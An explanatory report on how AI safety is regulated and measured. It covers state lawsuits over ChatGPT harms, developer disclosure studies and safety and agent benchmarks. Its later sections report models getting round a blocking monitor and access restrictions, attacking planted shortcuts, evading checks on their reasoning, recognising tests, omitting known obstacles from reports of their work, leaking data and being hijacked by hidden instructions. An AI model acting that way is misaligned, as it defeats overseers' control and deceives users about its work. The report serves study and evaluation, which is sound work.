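The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but this means detecting them in users rather than scoring a model. An earlier version of the bill required regular outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement. Companies have no guidance on how to check that their protocols work, but they have a financial reason to do so because anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

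New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human, but it doesn't require testing either. A second California bill, AB 1064, would have come closer to requiring it. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, among other things. A company could hardly have shown that its chatbot met this standard without testing it. On the day he signed SB 243, the governor vetoed AB 1064, saying it might amount to a ban on minors' use of such tools.

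In December 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to the companies again to demand more quality control and safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Such letters have no legal force, but several of the states that wrote them later sued.

### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first such case by a state. The claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

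On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also allege the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who had joined both letters, said that OpenAI was "hurting kids" and "lying to Iowans".

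OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards.

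The eight suits rest on state consumer protection law (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids*, 2026). A central charge is that OpenAI misled customers by calling ChatGPT safe, which gives the word a legal weight it lacks in most of the documents discussed so far. OpenAI could cite the August system card to show that it told the public about the decline on self-harm, and the states could cite the same passage to show that it knew of the decline and released the model anyway.

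The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its developer can show that it is aligned with human values. That remedy addresses loss of control, which has little to do with a chatbot flattering a teenager. A judge could easily accept the complaint about children and reject the request about self-improvement, but including both in one suit shows how broadly people now use the word "safety".

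### Did the word or the lawsuits bring the tests?

The case that the definition of safety shaped this testing is stronger than the dates of the lawsuits suggest. OpenAI named emotional reliance in 2024 and studied it in early 2025. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it said it was already working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. That was nearly three weeks before the Raine suit, so the suit can't have started that work. SB 243 didn't require the new tests either, because it doesn't require any.

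But naming the harm hadn't led to a routine test in over a year. OpenAI made the tests part of its baseline two months after the Raine suit and six weeks after the FTC asked how it tested its chatbots. Between the suit and that change, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan, which described the work as already under way but promised a focused effort to deliver it quickly. A company facing a wrongful-death claim and a federal inquiry has an obvious interest in showing that it tests for the harm in question.

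The lawsuits probably didn't create the idea of these tests, but they and the official pressure probably sped up the tests' adoption and helped make them routine. At about the same time, OpenAI changed how it classified emotional reliance, from a societal impact to study in 2024 to a baseline safety test in October 2025. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* treated this change of category as the main news. The safety label probably wasn't enough by itself to bring about the tests, because many documents had called bias a safety matter since 2023, and bias didn't gain tests as quickly.

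Anthropic also tests for self-harm and disordered eating, although it is not a defendant in any of the suits described here. Legal risk may still have influenced it, since it had received the attorneys general's first letter and could see what was happening to OpenAI. It may also have noticed that users were talking to Claude about their problems. Fearnley and Habli's explanation, that new technology creates both the harm and the wider use of the word "safety", fits Anthropic at least as well as fear of lawsuits does.

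The new tests don't seem to have displaced older ones at OpenAI. The October 2025 addendum reports 11 other categories of disallowed content alongside the two new ones, and the updated model improved on ten of them. The August 2026 card still devotes much of its length to biological and cyber capabilities. Software can grade thousands of replies cheaply, and the clinicians who advised on psychosis would not otherwise have been testing for bioweapons.

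## What developers report testing when they release a model

OpenAI publishes its mental-health scores in system cards, which are the main public record of what a developer tested before a release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 186 release reports and finds that most developers disclosed little about bias and other social harms, and that they have reported less about bias since 2022. OpenAI's newest cards, meanwhile, have long chapters on hacking, biology and agents that ignore restrictions.

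### 186 release reports

From July to October 2025, the researchers searched for developers' technical papers, system cards, blog posts and press releases. They also gathered 248 sources published after the models' release, most of them outsiders' peer-reviewed studies and leaderboards (public rankings of models). They scored how much detail these sources gave on seven subjects:

- bias, stereotypes and similar harms
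- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- performance that differs between groups of people
- energy use and carbon emissions
- privacy, such as a model repeating personal details from its training data
- the cost of building and running the model
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 on a subject it left out and 1 for a vague statement, such as a claim to have checked for bias. It scored 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 if it gave readers enough detail to understand the result. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects that depend on how people use a model, such as job losses.

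Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, and outsiders scored higher in all seven subjects. The comparison favors outsiders, because a release report scores 0 for every subject it leaves out, whereas the researchers found the outside studies by searching for those subjects. If a paper on bias had also scored 0 for carbon emissions, the outsiders' average could not have been so close to 3. The figures show that people who set out to study bias explain their work better than companies that mention it in passing, but not that outsiders cover each model more fully. Most outside attention also goes to popular American models.

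The developers' figure of 0.77 may be too high for release reports. The study's quarterly averages for those reports alone come to about 0.56, so the 0.77 probably includes reports that developers published later.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by running their own bias tests on a finished model, but they can't find out whom a company hired to label its data or what it paid them. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8.06%) mentioned this labour, and outside studies rarely did.

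The averages for four large American developers differ widely:

| Subject | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Sensitive content | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Energy and emissions | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Financial cost | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
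| Data and moderation labour | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Anthropic's safety framework scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' study, but the company ranks last of the four here and also below DeepSeek, which averaged 0.77. A company can evidently plan for catastrophic risks more carefully than its competitors and still publish nothing about its energy use.

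### When reporting on bias fell

The next table combines the quarterly scores into yearly averages, weighted by the number of models released in each quarter:

| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Energy and emissions | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
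| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Reuel and colleagues also compared each company's releases with its own earlier ones and found that reporting had declined at Meta, Google and Anthropic, so new developers that never reported much could explain only part of the overall decline. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release.

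One developer told the researchers that the company played down bias because of "the current political climate". That may explain why reporting stayed low in early 2025, but the decline began before Donald Trump won the presidential election. The average for bias fell from 0.91 in the first half of 2024 to 0.32 in the second, and the lowest quarter was July to September.

Reporting then partly recovered. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and the average for privacy rose from zero to 0.64, while the average for energy and emissions fell a little further. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect that August and may have contributed to the recovery, but the third quarter includes only 11 models. Their bias scores add up to 12 points, which could have come from just four fully detailed reports, so the recovery may only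 reflect which companies released models that summer.

### Why companies run these tests

In September 2025 the researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and non-profit developers. One at a commercial developer said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another mentioned compliance and wanting to know how much risk the company was taking on. A third said companies report nothing about the environment because it has become "a touchy subject" and they don't want to look bad.

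Developers reported testing for sensitive content more consistently than for any other subject, and the interviews suggest two reasons. Business customers fear being embarrassed by a chatbot that insults people, so toxic output already falls under ordinary corporate risk management. Sensitive content is also easier to define and measure than most other subjects, at least within one culture. Bias is less likely to embarrass a customer, because a model can be biased without any single answer looking wrong.

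Some gaps have more practical causes. Interviewees said that several of the subjects have no good testing methods, that designing them takes a lot of time, and that non-profit developers lack the staff. Energy use is different, since developers used to report it in some detail and then stopped.

The interviews give some support to the strengthening claim, mainly where a duty is binding. Nobody quoted in the study said a company had started a test because a document called some harm a safety matter. The ten interviewees are too few to represent the industry, and hardly any came from outside Europe and North America. Still, employees have little reason to make their companies sound less principled than they are.

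Reuel and colleagues suggest standard templates and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. New York's audit firms described clients who paid for a bias audit and then kept the result private, and legal protection might help with that problem. Unless lawmakers drafted it narrowly, it would also take evidence away from people harmed by a biased system.

### What the scores leave out

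The study scores companies on how fully they report their tests, so a company that tests thoroughly for bias but publishes nothing scores 0, while one that describes a poor test in full scores 3. The researchers say they did not judge whether the tests were sound, because most reports don't contain enough information to do so.

The study also left out the subjects on which frontier developers now spend much of their effort. It excluded reports of joint testing with Britain's AISI, METR and Apollo Research because the tests dealt with matters such as biosecurity. A developer could spend months testing for biological weapons without raising its score. The study therefore can't settle whether dilution occurred. Companies may have moved staff from bias testing to weapons testing, or they may have kept testing for bias and stopped writing about it.

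### Which results can hold up a release

OpenAI's publications from 2025 and 2026 include tests relevant to each of the main harms discussed so far, but its safety framework gives very different weight to the results. The last column of this table relies on the framework as OpenAI rewrote it in April 2025, except where the company has since added a rule:

| Harm | Example of a test | Testers include | What a bad result leads to |
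|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | OpenAI | Safeguards, even for use inside the company |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Biology benchmarks; refusals | OpenAI, SecureBio | Safeguards before release |
| Loss of control | Getting round restrictions | OpenAI, AISI, Apollo Research | Can block use inside the company |
| Privacy | Agents leaking data | OpenAI, Gray Swan | No threshold |
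| Self-harm | Conversations with simulated users | OpenAI | No threshold |
| Manipulation | Misleading users about finished work | OpenAI | No threshold |
| Bias | Political slant | OpenAI | No threshold |
| Job losses | Work tasks in GDPval | OpenAI, with human experts | No threshold |

A company can still delay a model over a harm that has no threshold in its framework, but the framework doesn't require it to. OpenAI has released a model that scored worse on self-harm than an earlier one.

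OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that threshold. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At this threshold, the framework requires safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI encrypted the model's saved copies, monitored all its tool use, and paused any project that did not yet comply. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI said that only a group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work at first.

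Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, reached a further threshold in November. Both were rated Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments", so even within the tracked categories, some tests count more toward a rating than others.

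Outside testing can lead a developer to change a model before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Such models are protected against biological misuse mainly by training that teaches them to refuse and by separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might never have noticed that one of the two protections was largely missing.

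SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Its work took 15 weekdays from first access, compared with the 20 business days appropriate under the EU Code for most kinds of testing, though OpenAI's own tests may have taken longer. There is no sign that the finding changed the release date.

Most of the outside studies that Reuel and colleagues collected appeared after the model was in use. This matters for the comparison with social harms because an outsider who finds a bias at that point can embarrass the developer, but it is too late to influence the decision to release the model.

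Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model sold in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The danger of these abilities therefore affects who may use which version, as well as whether Anthropic releases the model. Anthropic responded more lightly to weaker results on self-harm, mostly by changing the instructions the model receives on Anthropic's own website.

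Anthropic also relies on comparison with earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the new model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying traits. The EU Code allows similar reasoning for outside testing. Comparison saves work, but if Anthropic misjudged Fable 5, it may have carried the mistake over to Opus 5.

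### Tests of agents that break the rules

Much of the GPT-6 Astra card is about whether the model respects limits. OpenAI expanded these tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The table compares Astra with the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol, with their usual safeguards switched off for the first three tests:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
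| Worked round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted shortcut during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned the answers. The company warns that a rate of zero doesn't prove the model will respect every limit in real use. For example, OpenAI planted only two shortcuts in the hacking test.

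A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only during the test. According to the highlights of the GPT-6.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading checks on its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time, and so interprets similar scores from one model to the next as a decline. OpenAI released both GPT-6.2 models despite reporting that they were more likely to omit known obstacles when describing their work.

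OpenAI's tests of privacy in agents put the model in a simulated workplace and check, among other things, whether it sends data where it shouldn't. Astra did so in 4.3% of the relevant cases, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added its standard instructions about when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, while Astra's stayed almost the same, at 4.5%. These tests measure something different from the privacy score in the study of release reports, and they don't check whether the model repeats somebody's address from its training data.

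Gray Swan, an outside firm, used 1,810 known attacks to test whether hidden instructions could make Astra steal data, destroy it or move money. Given 15 attempts in each scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers who can keep trying may need only one success.

### Safetywashing

A model's score on a safety test may rise just because the model is more capable, even if nobody has made it safer. For this reason, Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety benchmarks can enable safetywashing, in which capability improvements are misrepresented as safety progress.

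OpenAI reports results on HealthBench, which it describes as a test of "health performance and safety". On the version for clinicians, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. A model that knows more medicine will usually give safer advice, which helps patients even if no safety work was involved. But readers can't tell from the scores how much of the 4.2-point gain came from safety work and how much would have come from any stronger model. A company that counted the whole gain as safety progress could cut its safety team and still report improvement every year.

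One way to check whether a safety benchmark measures something other than general ability is to compare many models' scores on both. A benchmark that ranks the models in nearly the same order as general ability adds little information, while one whose ranking is unrelated measures something separate. More capable models can also score worse on safety, as they do for help with weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 writes better than the much older GPT-2 but might be judged less safe, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

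When scores on a safety test closely track general ability, the test is poor evidence of deliberate safety work, though it may still be useful, since wrong medical advice hurts people. A broader definition of safety is likely to include more harms of this kind, because many everyday harms come from incompetence. China's standard, for instance, counts gross errors in medical services among its 31 risks. A developer can expect its scores on such items to rise with general ability, without any special effort, whereas a more capable model starts at a disadvantage on tests of help with weapons.

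### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They defined AI safety as preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, which is nearly as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, so tests of social bias count alongside tests of jailbreaks. They sorted the benchmarks by how well people already understood the risk:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
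|---|---|
| Known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 |
| New examples of risks that people expect but don't fully understand | 33 |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

This distribution is less damning than it seems, because a test needs to specify what counts as a failure, and that is hard to do for a danger nobody has thought of. However, Stelling and colleagues found a similar gap in company frameworks, almost none of which describe how to discover new risks.

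The scoring is a bigger weakness. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of cases that a model passes or fails, so a rude joke can count as much as instructions for making a poison. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the severity levels they use. The older safety engineers would have assessed both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

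To get closer to likelihood, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a large collection of real chatbot conversations:

| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
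| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last column applies their formula to their inputs. For the last two rows, the results differ from their published figures, which are equivalent to about 11,500 and 1,200 per million and rank violence above sexual content. The general point still holds after this correction: all four refusal rates are above 80%, yet the estimated number of bad answers varies by a factor of more than 800.

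The method assumes that the model fails on real requests as often as on benchmark requests, which are usually harder. It also leaves out severity, which can't be measured by counting queries. Eleven bad answers about self-harm may well matter more than 9,000 sexual ones.

### What 40 agent benchmarks measure

Chatbot benchmarks say little about a model that can send email or move money. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks for agents, published from 2023 to early 2026. They left out tests that only examine what a model writes, such as BBQ, the set of social-bias questions that made up much of the collection in *Bench-2-CoP*. Bias is not among their ten categories of risk either. They rate how well the benchmarks cover each category:

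| Coverage | Risks |
|---|---|
| High | Misuse of tools; interactions between agents; corrupted memory; privacy |
| Moderate to high | Escaping human control |
| Moderate | Harmful requests; hidden instructions; pursuing a goal in unintended ways |
| Low | Effects on the physical world and on software supply chains |
| Very low | Unreliable behaviour, such as acting on invented facts |

Li and colleagues caution that such ratings can overstate how deeply anyone has tested. They also counted the benchmarks by source of danger. Thirteen test danger from the material an agent reads, nine from other agents, eight from incentives built into the task, and four from a user who asks for something harmful. Only six test an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. OpenAI's card covers these tendencies further than most public research does, though outsiders can't easily repeat tests that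 a company keeps private.

Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure safety without checking whether the agent remains useful. An agent that refused every task would do very well on them. China's exam and Anthropic's self-harm tests avoid this fault.

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. On WASP, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can take over a web-browsing agent, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. Many went no further because the agents couldn't finish the attacker's task, which the benchmark's creators called "security by incompetence". This is the reverse of safetywashing, because the model's safety score should get worse as its abilities improve.

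Li and colleagues then ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks. One measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, two measure whether hidden instructions can hijack them, and one measures whether they break rules to meet a target. The researchers compared the four rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no overall agreement. The result was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so the rankings agreed no better than chance.

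If all four benchmarks had simply rewarded general ability, they would have ranked the models alike. They did not, which rules out the crudest form of safetywashing for the group, but individual benchmarks could still track general ability. If two favoured stronger models and two favoured weaker ones, the rankings would cancel out and W would be close to zero.

The disagreement also lets developers choose which results to report. A company that promises to test whether its agents are "safe" could report whichever of the four tests ranks its model highest and still keep its promise. The promise would be more informative if it specified whether the agent has to refuse to help a criminal, ignore a hidden instruction, or miss a sales target rather than break a rule.
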